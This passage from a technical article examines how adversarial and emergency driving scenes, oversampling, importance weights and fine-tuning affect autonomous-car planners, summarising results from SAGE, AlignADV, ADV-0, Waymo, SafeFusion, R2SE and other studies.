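blend = (1 − λ) × realistic version + λ × dangerous version

Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes the attacks more aggressive. The generator also learns to rank any path that respects the road layout above any path that doesn't. During training, the researchers gradually increase both λ and the frequency of attacks. Against a car that replays its recorded drive, SAGE at its most aggressive caused a collision in 76 per cent of scenes and CAT in 95 per cent, but CAT's attackers scored over eight times as high on a penalty for crossing lines.

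Mei and colleagues' method, AlignADV, trains the path generator to prefer attacks that the car could escape. It also predicts how likely the car is to fail in each scene and picks scenes in proportion to that probability, so a scene with an 80 per cent chance of failure comes up four times as often as one with a 20 per cent chance.

The third method, ADV-0, comes from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization*. Its attacker favours paths that reduce the car's total score, which includes progress and comfort as well as collisions. An attack can therefore succeed by making the car stall at a junction. This should discourage excessive caution, because a car that stops too readily will keep meeting scenes in which stopping lowers its score.

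In normal scenes the results were as follows, with the spread between training runs after each figure.

| Method and measure | No attackers | CAT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE: collisions (%) | 23 ± 2 | 18 ± 5 | 16 ± 5 |
| SAGE: route completion (%) | 72 ± 4 | 67 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 |
| AlignADV: collisions (%) | 18.65 ± 2.70 | 15.95 ± 1.30 | 11.80 ± 1.78 |
| AlignADV: route completion (%) | 73.69 ± 1.99 | 75.73 ± 1.53 | 79.30 ± 1.54 |
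| ADV-0: collisions (%) | 20.9 ± 3.0 | 18.3 ± 2.6 | 15.9 ± 1.9 |
| ADV-0: route completion (%) | 69.2 ± 3.5 | 72.0 ± 1.4 | 74.2 ± 1.1 |

All three new methods reduced collisions and got the cars further along their routes, so the cars did not become safer merely by driving more hesitantly. The ADV-0 figures are the most robust because they average results from six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five seeds each. The ranges for SAGE touch or overlap those of the cars trained without attackers.

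SAGE's cars were also slightly faster in normal scenes than the cars trained without attackers, and they drove more smoothly. When ADV-0 was tested on risky recordings with traffic that reacts, its cars had an average jerk of 1.65, compared with 2.78 for cars trained without attackers. This may be because cars that recognise trouble earlier can brake more gently. The near-miss rate was also lower, at 63 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

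The same study of SAGE contains the best evidence of overcaution. Nie and colleagues also trained cars against a simple rule-based attacker, which sometimes braked harder than any real vehicle could. In normal scenes these cars had the lowest collision rate, 13 per cent compared with 23 per cent for cars trained without attackers. But their average speed was a third lower and they completed only 63 per cent of their routes. A team that looked only at collisions would have chosen this version. Training with CAT had a milder effect of the same kind, reducing speed by a fifth and route completion from 72 to 67 per cent.

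In the other two studies, CAT raised route completion instead of lowering it, although the simulator was the same and the research groups overlap. A designer can't tell from any one of these papers how CAT will affect a particular car.

AlignADV's full method changes two things at once. It makes the attacks escapable, and it favours scenes that the car is likely to fail, whether those are attacks or ordinary recorded scenes. The first change alone, with scenes still chosen at random, lowered collisions from CAT's 15.95 per cent to 14.79 per cent, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Most of the improvement came after the researchers added the second change. Mei and colleagues did not try this selection on recorded traffic alone, so some of the benefit might have been available without adding any emergencies.

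The experiment by Mei and colleagues also gives little support to a stronger claim in their paper, that training on inescapable crashes severely reduces route completion and efficiency in normal traffic. They cite *Breaking Through Safety Performance Stagnation in Autonomous Vehicles with Dense Learning* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) for this claim. But in their own test, cars trained with CAT, whose attacks were not limited to avoidable crashes, completed slightly more of their routes than cars trained without attackers.

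Even the best car in the table collided in about one in eight normal scenes, each only nine seconds long. Such a car still has to learn to keep clear of other vehicles, which practice with attackers can teach. A car that already drives well has less to gain from that practice and more to lose. The three studies therefore show that emergency training can improve the normal driving of a car that drives poorly, but the effect on a car that is ready for the road could be different.

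### Screening scenes before training

To check whether the car could escape an attack, Mei and colleagues have a simple driving program try. An attack passes if the program avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of the route. Before the researchers retrained their path generator, 606 attacks, or about 4 per cent, failed this test. Afterwards 20 failed, and the attacks still came just as close, with an average minimum time to collision of about 0.58 seconds.

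The four per cent figure probably understates the problem. The study's numbers match a count of all 32 predicted paths in each of its 480 scenes, which means more than one inescapable path per scene on average. CAT selects the path most likely to cause a collision, so it would tend to pick the inescapable ones.

The test can also misclassify individual scenes. The driving program gets the other vehicles' future positions from the simulator, which no real car can do. It may start braking for the van in the earlier example before the van has moved, and the scene would then count as escapable. But in an emergency the program only brakes or accelerates while following its lane, so it will fail some scenes that a car could escape by steering.

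Once impossible scenes are screened out, designers must still decide how dangerous the rest should be. ADV-0 tested different levels of danger. Its software estimates the car's score *J* against each path and picks a path with a probability proportional to exp(−*J*/τ). When τ is close to zero, it always picks the path that is worst for the car. When τ is large, it picks almost at random. Cars learned best at a moderate τ of 0.1. The researchers suspect that the harshest setting overwhelmed the car early in training, while at 5.0 the attacks were too weak to expose its faults.

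A team can improve on both checks by withholding information about future events from the driving program and recording the car's speed just before the attack becomes visible. If the program escapes only when it has slowed down before there is anything to react to, the scene is likely to teach the car to slow down for harmless traffic.

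## Setting the share of emergencies in training, and how too many distort judgement

Even well-chosen emergency scenes can do harm if a car is trained on too many of them. Adding them is a form of oversampling, which means showing a kind of scene in training more often than it occurs on the road. Developers have to decide how much to oversample.

### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Each training step takes a batch of scenes and calculates how each scene would change the model's parameters. The average of these changes estimates the gradient, the direction of change that would most improve the model over all its driving. If a batch holds 512 scenes and one scene in 10,000 is an emergency, about 95 per cent of batches contain no emergency. The rest usually contain only one, which may be unrepresentative of emergencies in general.

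Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, state a theorem about this problem. They divide scenes into ordinary ones, A, and rare critical ones, B. Let *Y* be the change that a scene calls for in one parameter. The usual estimate averages *Y* over the whole batch. A second estimate keeps *Y* for the rare scenes and puts zero in its place for the ordinary ones. The theorem requires that

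E[*Y* × 1(A)] = 0

where E means the average over all driving and 1(A) is 1 for an ordinary scene and 0 for a rare one. Ordinary scenes, in other words, add nothing to the average gradient. Single ordinary scenes may still push the parameter up or down, as long as the pushes cancel out.

Under this condition, both estimates are right on average, and the second is at least as steady. To say how much steadier, Liu and Feng assume that *Y*² is as large on average in rare scenes as in all scenes. If *p* is the probability of a rare scene, the variance of a single term in the second estimate is

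*p* × E[*Y*²] − E[*Y*]² ≤ *p* × (E[*Y*²] − E[*Y*]²)

and the bracket on the right is the variance of a single term in the usual estimate. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the usual estimate has at least 10,000 times the variance of the second, so its typical error is at least 100 times as large. The ordinary scenes contribute noise and no information. Liu and Feng accordingly suggest training only on rare events as one possible remedy.

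Whether the condition holds depends on what the model is learning. In the paper's example, a model controls the surrounding vehicles in a simulator and learns to attack a car under test. A minute in which nobody comes near the car contains almost nothing about how to attack it, so engineers can drop that minute. But if the model being trained drives the car itself, the same minute teaches it to hold a lane at a steady speed. The average gradient from ordinary scenes is then not zero, and an estimate that ignores them is wrong by exactly that amount, even if its variance is low.

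The condition can also seem to hold when it doesn't. Once a car drives well in ordinary traffic, training on ordinary scenes hardly changes its parameters on average, so a team might conclude that it can leave those scenes out. But when emergency training shifts the parameters, training on ordinary scenes would push them back. If those scenes are missing from the training mix, nothing corrects the shift, and the car can start to lose its everyday skills.

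Liu and Feng add that the condition need not hold exactly, provided ordinary scenes contribute far less than rare ones. That is a demanding requirement for a car that has to drive in ordinary traffic. Their theorem gives developers a good reason to include emergencies in training more often than they occur on the road, but a much weaker reason to train on little else.

### How a distorted mix causes false alarms

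The training mix changes how often a warning sign comes before real trouble. Take a van that drifts towards the lane line. Suppose that vans do this in 50 per cent of emergencies and 0.5 per cent of ordinary scenes, so that the cue is 100 times likelier in an emergency. Bayes' rule says how a cue should change the odds:

odds of an emergency after the cue = odds before the cue × 100

If one scene in 10,000 on the road is an emergency, the odds of an emergency are 1 to 9,999 before the van drifts and about 1 to 100 after, which is a probability of about 1 per cent. In a million scenes, for example, the van drifts in 50 of the 100 emergencies and in about 5,000 ordinary scenes, so about 1 per cent of the drifts happen in emergencies.

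If half the training scenes are emergencies, the odds of an emergency are even before the cue and 100 to 1 after it, which is a probability of about 99 per cent. A model trained on this mix learns that a drifting van almost always means an emergency, so it brakes. On the road, about 99 in 100 of these brakings are needless.

The distortion sets in at shares that sound modest:

| Share of emergencies in training | Probability of an emergency, given the cue |
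|---|---|
| 0.01% (as on the road) | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

When the true probability of an emergency is 1 per cent, the car should still slow down if missing an emergency is more than 99 times as bad as a needless slowdown. Designers can put that preference into the training score, where they can see it and debate it. Oversampling emergencies adds the preference less visibly, because showing them 100 times as often has the same average effect as counting mistakes in them 100 times as heavily. A team that does both may end up with a car that slows down far more readily than it intended.

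The effect of the training mix also depends on how clear the cue is. If the van is already halfway into the car's lane, and that is ten million times more likely in an emergency than otherwise, the true probability of an emergency is 99.9 per cent and oversampling can hardly raise it. Oversampling distorts judgement when cues are ambiguous, as they often are in everyday driving, for example when people stand near the kerb or cars edge out of driveways.

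An end-to-end planner trained by imitation tends to do whatever drivers most often did after similar cues in its training data, even if it never calculates a probability. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of the car that learned to wait behind every parked van.

### Correcting the mix with weights

Engineers can oversample emergencies and then correct for it with importance weights. They multiply each scene's effect on the parameters by

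weight = share of such scenes on the road ÷ share in training

With a half-and-half mix, an emergency gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 and an ordinary scene gets 0.9999/0.5, or almost 2. In a million training scenes, the van drifts in 250,000 emergencies and 2,500 ordinary scenes. After weighting, these count as 50 and about 5,000, so the probability of an emergency when the van drifts is back to 1 per cent.

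Weighting the scenes makes the gradient estimates noisier. In the half-and-half mix, the emergencies count for almost nothing, so a batch of 1,000 scenes estimates the average gradient about as precisely as 500 unweighted scenes would if all scenes were equally variable. More extreme mixes add more noise. If only 1 per cent of the training scenes are ordinary, each of those gets a weight of about 100, and one unusual scene can distort the parameters. Engineers can compromise by raising every weight to a power β between 0 and 1, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction.

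If a model outputs an explicit probability, engineers can instead correct it after training by dividing the odds by about 10,000. They can't do this with a planner that outputs only a path, because there is no probability to adjust.

### Waymo's comparison of training mixes

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Waymo, reported an early and unusually direct test of the training mix. The team started with more than 14,000 hours of driving, cut into over five million ten-second segments. In a random sample, about half the segments had no other moving road users, and another quarter had some that were not necessarily close enough to matter.

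To rank the segments by difficulty, the researchers used simulations that Waymo had already run to test other planners. They trained a model on 5,600 segments in which the planner had caused a collision or near miss, and 80,000 in which it hadn't. They then used this model to score every segment in the new dataset, and divided the segments into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. The hardest group consists mostly of difficult traffic rather than emergencies, because an expert had driven through every segment in real life.

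They trained planners by imitation learning on different mixes, with ten seeds for each. Apart from one baseline that used everything, each planner in the main comparison used only a tenth of the data. Three of the mixes favoured hard segments:

- The "hardest 10%" mix used only the most difficult group.
- The "uniform" mix gave all difficulty scores about equal representation. Hard scores are rare, so the hardest group supplied about 57 per cent of the training segments and the easiest about 2 per cent.
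- The "gradual" schedule began with equal shares and moved towards the harder groups. The hardest group's share rose from 10 per cent to about 26 per cent halfway through training and 34 per cent at the end.

The test set was 20,000 segments drawn at random from later driving, so its mix of situations matched real traffic. The other road users followed their recorded paths. A drive failed if the car hit someone, left the road or departed from its route. The figures are averages over the seeds, with standard errors.

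| Training data | Collisions (%) | Route progress (%) | Any failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 1.46 ± 0.09 | 81.21 ± 0.39 | 3.33 ± 0.20 |
| Random 10% | 1.50 ± 0.09 | 81.12 ± 0.37 | 3.28 ± 0.13 |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15 ± 0.11 | 81.88 ± 0.41 | 5.91 ± 0.13 |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23 ± 0.09 | 77.95 ± 1.33 | 3.10 ± 0.10 |
| Uniform mix | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 80.67 ± 0.73 | 3.07 ± 0.17 |
| Gradual schedule | 1.25 ± 0.04 | 80.48 ± 0.36 | 2.92 ± 0.11 |

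All three hard mixes reduced collisions in traffic as it naturally occurs. Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, which suggests that this planner had little more to learn from further ordinary segments. Training on easy segments alone led to nearly three times as many collisions.

Bronstein and colleagues also compared the cars on test segments grouped by difficulty. In the easiest tenth and the fourth-easiest tenth, the cars trained on the hardest 10% or the uniform mix did no better than those trained on a random 10%, and sometimes did worse, especially at staying on the road and following the route. The researchers attribute this to easy segments having become too rare in training. The overall scores of these cars still improved because collisions are concentrated in the hard segments, where the cars did much better.

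The gradual schedule did best overall. It reduced both collisions and route failures by about a seventh compared with training on all data, and it still performed well on the easy segments. But its lead over the other two hard mixes in total failures is small enough to be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the gradual change itself helped, because the schedule used fewer of the hardest segments. Averaged over training, they made up about a quarter of its segments, against 57 per cent in the uniform mix, and the researchers did not test a constant mix with a quarter.

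In an appendix experiment, a planner trained on the hardest and easiest tenths together, with no schedule, failed in 2.94 per cent of segments, almost exactly as often as the planner given hard driving gradually. It used twice as much data, but the result suggests that keeping enough easy driving in the mix matters more than introducing hard driving slowly. In a second experiment, a planner trained on only the hardest 1 per cent failed in 3.66 per cent of segments, more often than with ordinary training, although its collision rate was slightly lower, at 1.39 per cent. That planner also had a tenth as much data, so the extreme mix may not be the only cause of the higher failure rate.

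Some results also suggest excessive caution. Planners trained on the hardest 10% covered about three percentage points less of the expert's distance, and their progress varied more than three times as much between seeds. Bronstein and colleagues also tested the cars among simulated vehicles that could react. Cars trained on a random 10% made 84.6% of the expert's progress, while those trained on the uniform mix made only 75.5%. The uniform-mix cars had fewer collisions (1.16% against 1.47%) and left the road less than half as often. This test used busier scenes, with at least eight vehicles that could react, so the reactions alone may not explain the nine-point gap in progress. The researchers said they could not yet explain it. One would expect such a gap if the cars gave way too readily, but the researchers did not count needless braking or measure comfort.

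### What happened when Waymo corrected the mix

The same appendix tests importance weights. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers checked which difficulty groups the planner handled worst and sampled more from those. In the strong version, at least three-quarters of the segments soon came from the hardest group. The researchers then tried no correction from the weights, a half correction (β = 0.5) and a full one.

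| Correction | Collisions, mild oversampling (%) | Collisions, strong oversampling (%) | Any failure, strong oversampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 ± 0.02 | 1.06 ± 0.03 | 2.88 ± 0.08 |
| Half | 1.39 ± 0.11 | 1.47 ± 0.10 | 3.36 ± 0.20 |
| Full | 1.63 ± 0.09 | 1.99 ± 0.07 | 3.93 ± 0.25 |

In theory, a fully corrected planner has the same training objective as one trained on a random sample. With strong oversampling, however, its collision rate was a third higher, at 1.99 per cent compared with 1.50 per cent. The likely reason is extra noise, because training used few examples from the easier groups and gave them large weights.

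The uncorrected planner did better than both, and its route progress, at 81.2 per cent, was no lower than normal. This does not fit the simple version of the false-alarm argument, which predicts that a planner trained on such a lopsided mix should hesitate more. One possible reason is that imitation learning scores how closely the planner follows the expert, so tiny deviations on thousands of empty roads can outweigh a large one that causes a crash. Extra weight on hard segments brings the training target closer to what the engineers care about. Another possible reason is that the experts in the hard segments mostly kept driving, so a planner that copies them learns to handle dense traffic rather than to brake or swerve, as it would from real emergencies. The Bayes calculation matters most when the right response to a cue differs sharply between an emergency and an ordinary scene.

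The adaptive sampling may also have protected easy driving, because a group that the planner started to handle badly would return to the training mix. This is a guess, because Bronstein and colleagues did not report these planners' results by group. Their lowest failure rate, 2.83 per cent, came from a related method with a different setting for the weights. But it was the best of 23 versions, and with that many, a gain of a few tenths of a point could easily be luck.

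### A test with simulated crashes

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, varied the share of scenes that had ended in a crash, rather than the share of difficult driving as in the Waymo study. They used a language model and a traffic generator to produce about 1,900 crashes in which other vehicles hit the car, keeping only those where the car had at least one path to escape. They trained on 1,702 of these and tested on the other 200.

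Crash scenes contain no good driving to copy, so the researchers' method, SafeFusion, does not train the planner by imitation. The planner chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from real driving. A simulator scores every path in every training scene on measures such as collisions, progress and comfort, and the planner learns to predict the scores. The researchers began with a planner already trained on ordinary data, then continued training it on batches drawn at random from the ordinary and crash datasets.

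They report a 56 per cent improvement in collision-prone scenes, from 0.266 to 0.415 on a version of the composite score PDMS, while the score for ordinary driving barely changed, from 0.831 to 0.832. The 56 per cent figure overstates the benefit of the crash scenes, because the planner that scored 0.266 had learned partly by imitation, and a version trained without imitation or crash scenes already scored 0.336. The crash scenes account for the rise from 0.336 to 0.415, an improvement of about 24 per cent.

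More useful to a designer is their test of three mixes:

| Ordinary batches per crash batch | Score in crash scenes | Score in ordinary scenes | Route progress in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner, no crash scenes | 0.266 | 0.831 | 0.761 |
| 15 | 0.404 | 0.835 | 0.756 |
| 10 | 0.415 | 0.832 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.411 | 0.802 | 0.711 |

Cutting the ordinary batches from ten to five per crash batch raised the crash share from 9 to 17 per cent. Performance in crash scenes did not improve, while progress in ordinary ones fell by more than four percentage points. The collision term also worsened, from 0.980 to 0.967, as did the time-to-collision term. Extra caution alone would explain the slower driving but not the worse safety scores, so the larger share of crashes seems to have damaged the car's ordinary judgement more generally.

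Even the best mix probably fixed some errors and introduced others. Wang and colleagues found that SafeFusion raised the score from 0.264 to 0.400 on the ordinary scenes where the original planner had collided or come too close. If the average over all ordinary scenes stayed the same, SafeFusion must have done slightly worse on the scenes that the original had handled well. Some of this would happen with any retraining, because two versions of a planner rarely fail in exactly the same scenes. Only the results for individual scenes could show whether the new errors share a pattern, such as braking for harmless vehicles.

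The study provides limited evidence about the right share. The ordinary test set had only 136 samples, the other vehicles could not react, and the researchers don't report how much the results varied between seeds. The drop at the highest crash share is large for this score, but the small differences between the other two mixes could easily be noise.

### Which scenes matter as well as how many

Newer work suggests that some emergencies are more useful for training than others, which a fixed percentage doesn't account for. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) generated 50 training scenes for each of two planners, targeting that planner's weaknesses and pairing each scene with a safe escape path. Fine-tuning on these scenes cut the collision rate in a simulated crash test from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent for one planner and from 37.5 to 19.2 per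 cent for the other, and largely preserved normal driving. When the second planner trained on the scenes made for the first, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points, instead of 18.3. A small number of scenes aimed at a planner's weaknesses may therefore provide much of the benefit with less risk to everyday driving.

The effect of emergency training also depends on the response each scene teaches. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, fine-tuned a planner on generated emergencies and found that it failed less often in critical scenes. The size of the gain depended more on how long a gap the example driver left to the vehicle ahead than on the software that generated the scenes. Two teams that train on the same share of emergencies could therefore produce cars that drive differently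 if one teaches a longer following distance.

*OpenLongTail* (2026), which turns videos of rare situations into training data, reports that its generated data helped by covering more kinds of situation, not only by adding examples. If a team fills a 10 per cent share with near-copies of one cut-in, the training data overstates how common emergencies are just as much as a varied 10 per cent would, but the car learns about very few kinds of emergency.

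### Letting test results set the mix

Since no formula gives the right share, several teams have tried to find it by training on a mix, testing the result and adjusting. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, kept a fixed set of 85,000 real scenes and chose which simulated scenes to add. They sorted the scenes into 64 groups, tested the planner on each group and estimated how its score would change if they added more scenes from each. Their estimate allows for diminishing returns and for training on one group improving results on similar ones. They repeated the cycle five times.

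The scores below come from the extended version of PDMS.

| Planner and simulated scenes added | Hard test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, none | 24.4 | 81.5 |
| TransFuser, 237,000 unguided | 30.2 | 84.4 |
| TransFuser, 100,000 chosen | 33.3 | 84.5 |
| DiffusionDrive, none | 27.5 | 84.2 |
| DiffusionDrive, 237,000 unguided | 32.6 | 85.9 |
| DiffusionDrive, 100,000 chosen | 33.5 | 85.9 |

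Both planners performed as well or better when trained on chosen scenes than on larger unguided sets, and they improved at both ordinary and hard driving. Many of the added scenes were variations on everyday traffic, so this result is weaker evidence about emergencies than SafeFusion's.

Training on the chosen scenes also made both planners much less steady from one moment to the next in the second stage of the hard test, where they start from simulated positions. The extended score includes a comfort term that compares each plan with the one just before it. On this term, TransFuser fell from 70.6 to 46.9 and DiffusionDrive from 72.8 to 46.1. The total score still rose because the comfort term has little weight. In the ordinary test, the comfort term did not fall.

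NVIDIA researchers approached the problem by estimating when each kind of data stops helping. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, train a few small pilot models for each group of data and fit the curve

gain from *n* clips = *a* × (1 − exp(−*n*/τ))

Here *a* is the most that the group can add, and τ determines how quickly the benefit runs out. The method always takes the next clip from the group with the largest expected gain. Suppose, for illustration, that emergencies have *a* = 1 and τ = 100, while city driving has *a* = 2 and τ = 2,000. The first emergency clip adds about ten times as much as the first city clip, but after about 230 emergency clips the expected gains are equal and the method switches to city driving. The best share of emergencies therefore starts high and falls as the budget grows.

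Dimlioglu and colleagues applied this to data from four cities. With 4,000 added clips, their method scored 84.25, compared with 80.38 for random selection, and it could match random selection with about 82 per cent fewer clips. Simpler ways of choosing hard clips did less well. Choosing the clips with the model's lowest scores worked well up to about 800 clips, then fell behind. Choosing the clips the model was most uncertain about scored only 73.46, far below random selection and barely above the starting model's 72.0.

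Their curve can flatten, but it can't rise and then fall, so it could not represent what happened to SafeFusion's ordinary driving when the crash share went up. It also treats each group's effect as separate from the others, as the researchers acknowledge. A designer who used it for emergencies would need to add a limit on how far the everyday scores may fall.

In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for good mixes instead of assuming any such curve. They train copies of a planner on different mixes, keep the copies that drive best, and train those further on variations of their mixes. Compared with training on recorded traffic, this reduced the shortfall in performance by up to 25 per cent. A fixed strategy based on the winning mixes, which needs less computation, achieved 19 per cent. The most useful mix changed as the planner improved, emphasising different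 challenges at different stages. That gives some support to schedules like Waymo's, though the winning mixes did not simply get harder. They ranked the copies by one combined score, which could hide a loss in everyday driving.

### Whether more ordinary data would be enough

If a recording were large enough to contain plenty of emergencies, a developer could keep the natural proportions and avoid the distortion. Waymo's 2022 result made this look hopeless, because ten times as much data brought no improvement. But *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a later Waymo study, used 447,000 hours of driving and increased the size of the model along with the data. Failures in closed-loop simulation fell steadily as the computing effort grew. The planner in the 2022 study may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from more data.

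Their definition of failure helps in judging caution because it includes making far less progress than the human driver, as well as far more. But before the test they adjusted every model to be about equally assertive, which would hide it if one model tended to drive more cautiously than the others. They filtered the recordings for interesting and varied driving but did not compare different mixes of scenarios, which they list among the questions still to investigate.

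*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows why learning rare skills from driving data in its natural proportions takes so much data. The researchers trained NVIDIA planners on between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings, of which 92 per cent was lane keeping, 5 per cent turns and 3 per cent lane changes. Lane keeping improved fastest and lane changes more slowly. Reducing the error in the predicted path by a further 5 per cent would take an estimated 273,000 more hours. In simulated motorway driving, the distance the car covered before leaving the road stopped improving at about one kilometre, after only 256 hours of data. The researchers suggest adding examples of recovery from near failures, which would again mean deciding how many to add.

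They also tested whether small experiments can predict large ones. They used results from training on up to 2,048 hours of data to estimate how much the smaller of their two models would need to reach the accuracy it achieved with 8,192 hours. The estimates were too low, at 4,793 hours overall and 2,789 for turns. The bigger model needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best overall result. A team that finds a good share of emergencies in small runs therefore has to test it again with the full dataset and the model it plans to release.

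## Adding emergency skills to a trained model without losing old ones

Developers who want a car to handle emergencies better usually start with a model that already drives well. Fine-tuning it on a few thousand new scenes takes far less computing than retraining it on everything, but can cause forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when later training changes the parameters that supported it.

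### How a car forgets

In a simplified example, a car has a single parameter, *w*, which sets how hard it brakes when another vehicle edges towards its lane. In everyday traffic the best value is 1 metre per second squared, because the other driver usually corrects the drift. In emergencies the best value is 6. The car's error is the squared distance between *w* and the best value, so it is (*w* − 1)² in everyday traffic and (*w* − 6)² in emergencies. Everyday training has already set *w* to 1. Fine-tuning on emergencies alone then moves *w* a tenth of the remaining way towards 6 at each training step.

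| Training steps | *w* | Emergency error | Everyday error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 20.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 19.3 |

The first step barely raises the everyday error, because a small move away from the best value for everyday driving does little harm. Between the tenth step and the twentieth, the emergency error falls by only 2.7 while the everyday error rises by 8.7. The team doesn't see this rise during training, because it calculates the gradient from emergencies only, and on those scenes the car improves at every step.

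A real planner has millions of parameters, and it could use some of them to tell the two situations apart, for example by how fast the other vehicle is moving sideways. A car that braked gently for a slow drift and hard for a fast one would do well in both. But training on emergencies alone doesn't require the model to learn the difference, because braking hard for every drift works just as well in the scenes it trains on.

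### Reinforcement learning on the hardest scenes

Liu and colleagues, who warned about overfitting to hard cases, designed a method called R2SE to prevent it. They ran a planner that had learned by imitation over its own training data and gave each clip a difficulty score, based mainly on how badly the planner did on the composite score PDMS. They selected the hardest 1 per cent, added some randomly chosen clips, and trained the planner on this set by reinforcement learning, with replayed traffic. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that modify the output of the original ones.

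The hard cases were the scenes where this particular planner scored worst. Scenes like that can involve blurred camera images or awkward turns as well as imminent crashes, so the experiment is about difficult driving more than about emergencies. The researchers tested several versions on 12,146 NAVSIM scenes:

| Training | No at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Route progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
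| Imitation only (starting model) | 98.1 | 95.3 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without imitation | 99.0 | 96.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with imitation | 98.7 | 97.0 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| Full method, with a switch between old and new behaviour | 99.0 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 91.6 |

Reinforcement learning without imitation cut the points lost to collisions from 1.9 to 1.0 and raised the total score, but the car made less progress. When the researchers restored the imitation objective, progress rose to 84.3 and the collision score fell by 0.3. Each training step then also pulled the car towards what a human driver had done, which gave it the information about ordinary driving that the one-parameter car lacked. The full method's progress of 86.8 is close to the human drivers' 87.5, so the car does not seem to have become too aggressive.

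The researchers describe the result of training without imitation as catastrophic forgetting. The 0.9-point fall in progress is weak evidence for that, because they don't report how much results varied between seeds, and one NAVSIM model's total score varied by about a point between seeds. The 3.4-point gap in progress between training with and without imitation is stronger evidence, as is the drop of 3.1 to 7.3 points in PDMS when they repeatedly fine-tuned by reinforcement learning without R2SE's protections. With R2SE, the score rose at each stage when they added the training data in five parts.

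The researchers also varied how many scenes counted as hard. PDMS was 91.2 with only the scenes on which the planner had scored zero (about 500 scenes, or 0.45 per cent of the data), 91.6 with the hardest 1 per cent, 91.4 with 5 per cent and 90.9 with 10 per cent. They suggest that a looser limit lets in scenes that are only slightly hard, which makes it difficult for the switch to detect where the new skills apply. The differences in score are small enough to be due to chance, but about 500 scenes produced most of the improvement.

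In a separate test on Bench2Drive, R2SE raised success at emergency braking from 83.3 to 90.0 per cent, but success at merging fell from 58.8 to 53.3 per cent. This loss does not show in the overall success rate, which rose from 67.3 to 69.5 per cent. Each category contains few routes, so the fall in merging could be due to chance, but merging is an everyday skill and a team would want to check whether the fall is real.

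### When more practice makes a car worse

How long the training lasts also matters. In *MindDrive*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a model that had learned to drive by imitation and trained it further by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The 44 training routes covered merging, overtaking, traffic signs, giving way and emergency braking. A drive earned +1 if the car reached its destination, and ended with −1 if the car had a collision, ran a red light, ignored a stop sign or strayed from its route. The table shows success rates on Bench2Drive after each round of training.

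| Rounds of training | All routes (%) | Overtaking (%) | Emergency braking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.30 | 66.67 | 60.00 |
| 1 | 48.61 | 64.44 | 60.00 |
| 2 | 55.09 | 75.56 | 68.33 |
| 3 | 53.24 | 64.44 | 66.67 |
| 4 | 46.30 | 53.33 | 61.67 |
| 5 | 45.12 | 48.89 | 61.07 |

After five rounds of extra training, the car was still slightly better at emergency braking than before, but its success rate on the overtaking routes had fallen from two-thirds to under half. Tests of emergency braking alone would have missed this decline.

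Fu and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting, as the model overfitted to its recent practice. But overtaking made up 22.7 per cent of the practice routes and emergency braking only 13.6 per cent, so the car lost a skill it was still practising. The scoring may have contributed, because a car that stays behind an obstacle gives up the chance of +1 but avoids the −1. The car might have learned to stop trying to overtake, like the one in the earlier example that waited behind every van. The researchers did not test this explanation.

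The gain after two rounds is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose that stopping point from results on the same benchmark, and the 44 practice routes were among the 220 test routes. Success still rose on the routes not used for practice, from 54.7 to 59.4 per cent. A team could use the same approach more safely by measuring everyday driving after every round, on scenes reserved for that test, and keeping the last version that stays within the team's limits for everyday driving.

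### Forgetting without emergency training

Models can also lose old skills when the new training has nothing to do with emergencies. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned from general images and text before developers fine-tuned them on driving data. They collected 1,000 pictures of road scenes that included something rare, such as geese or a police officer, and asked each model to point out the noteworthy objects. Another language model graded the answers, giving one point for each object the tested model clearly perceived and half a point for a vague mention.

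One model with three billion parameters scored 36.8 before fine-tuning and 23.6 after the researchers trained all its parameters on driving data, retaining 64 per cent of its score. Meanwhile, its score for answering questions about traffic rose from 28.7 to 35.4. Models fine-tuned on varied data generally retained more than those trained on a single dataset. Here, training on ordinary driving may have weakened knowledge that a car needs in rare situations, whereas Basl and Behrends's programmer worries that training for emergencies will worsen ordinary driving. However, the test scores what a model writes, so a model that has learned to answer briefly could lose points for objects it still recognises.

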